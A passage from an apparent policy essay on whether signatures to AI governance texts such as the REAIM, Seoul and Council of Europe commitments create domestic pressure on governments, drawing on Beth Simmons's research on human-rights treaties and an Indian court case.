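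Some officials said that the Hague and Seoul texts were informing their national strategies and had fed into their legal reviews of weapons. Many African strategies appeared in 2024 and 2025, which participants took as a sign that the regional meetings had worked. This testimony is the most direct evidence that the REAIM process influenced national policy, but governments gave it to the organizers, in a study funded by two of the host countries, South Korea and Spain. African governments might have written strategies in those years anyway, given how much attention AI was getting. The officials gave some of the credit to the meetings, which governments could attend without endorsing anything.

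### When a promise helps critics at home

The most important argument for collecting signatures is that they can create domestic pressure on a government to keep its commitments. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons looked for this pressure because other governments have little reason to punish a state for mistreating its own citizens. Simmons argued that ratification can put a subject on the national agenda, give lawyers an argument in court, and encourage people to organize, because they can now demand what their government has promised.

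Simmons found that these effects were strongest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor secure dictatorships. Citizens of stable democracies usually have the rights already, and people under secure dictatorships cannot safely sue or protest. People in the countries in between have both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of success. Ratifying the UN Convention against Torture was associated with a reduction in torture in those countries, but made little difference elsewhere. To deal with selection, Simmons used factors that affect whether a country ratifies but should not directly affect how it treats people, such as how difficult its constitution makes ratification. Critics can question whether any such factor is entirely unrelated to a country's respect for rights, but selection alone is unlikely to explain the pattern across types of government.

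India is a clear example of the route through the courts. It ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1993 but had no law on sexual harassment at work. Activists brought a case after the gang rape of a social worker, and in 1997 the Supreme Court relied partly on the convention to issue binding guidelines for employers, which applied until parliament passed a law in 2013. The government had not intended this when it ratified, and the count of parties in 1993 would have risen by only one.

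For the same thing to happen with AI, the text has to contain a promise specific enough that someone can show the government broke it. The people harmed need to know that AI was involved, and they need courts, a press or a parliament that can act without the government's permission. The government's failure must also be one that pressure could correct.

The Council of Europe convention, which requires parties to let people contest decisions, could meet these conditions once it takes effect. Simmons's findings suggest it would matter most in countries such as Albania and Ukraine, both signatories, where institutions are weaker than in Norway but citizens can go to court and campaign.

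Military AI texts rarely meet the conditions. The people most at risk usually live in another country, cannot vote there and may never learn that software helped choose the target. The promises are also non-binding and often qualified with words such as "appropriate", which leaves a court little to enforce. Members of parliament can still cite them in questions, such as whether a defence ministry that endorsed the A Coruña text has written testing requirements into its contracts.

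The closest precedent in the AI summits is the letter in which sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledges. The episode partly fits Simmons's account, because critics could cite a public promise and the company had to answer them. But no court could hear the complaint, and the parliamentarians had no way to obtain the records that would have settled it.
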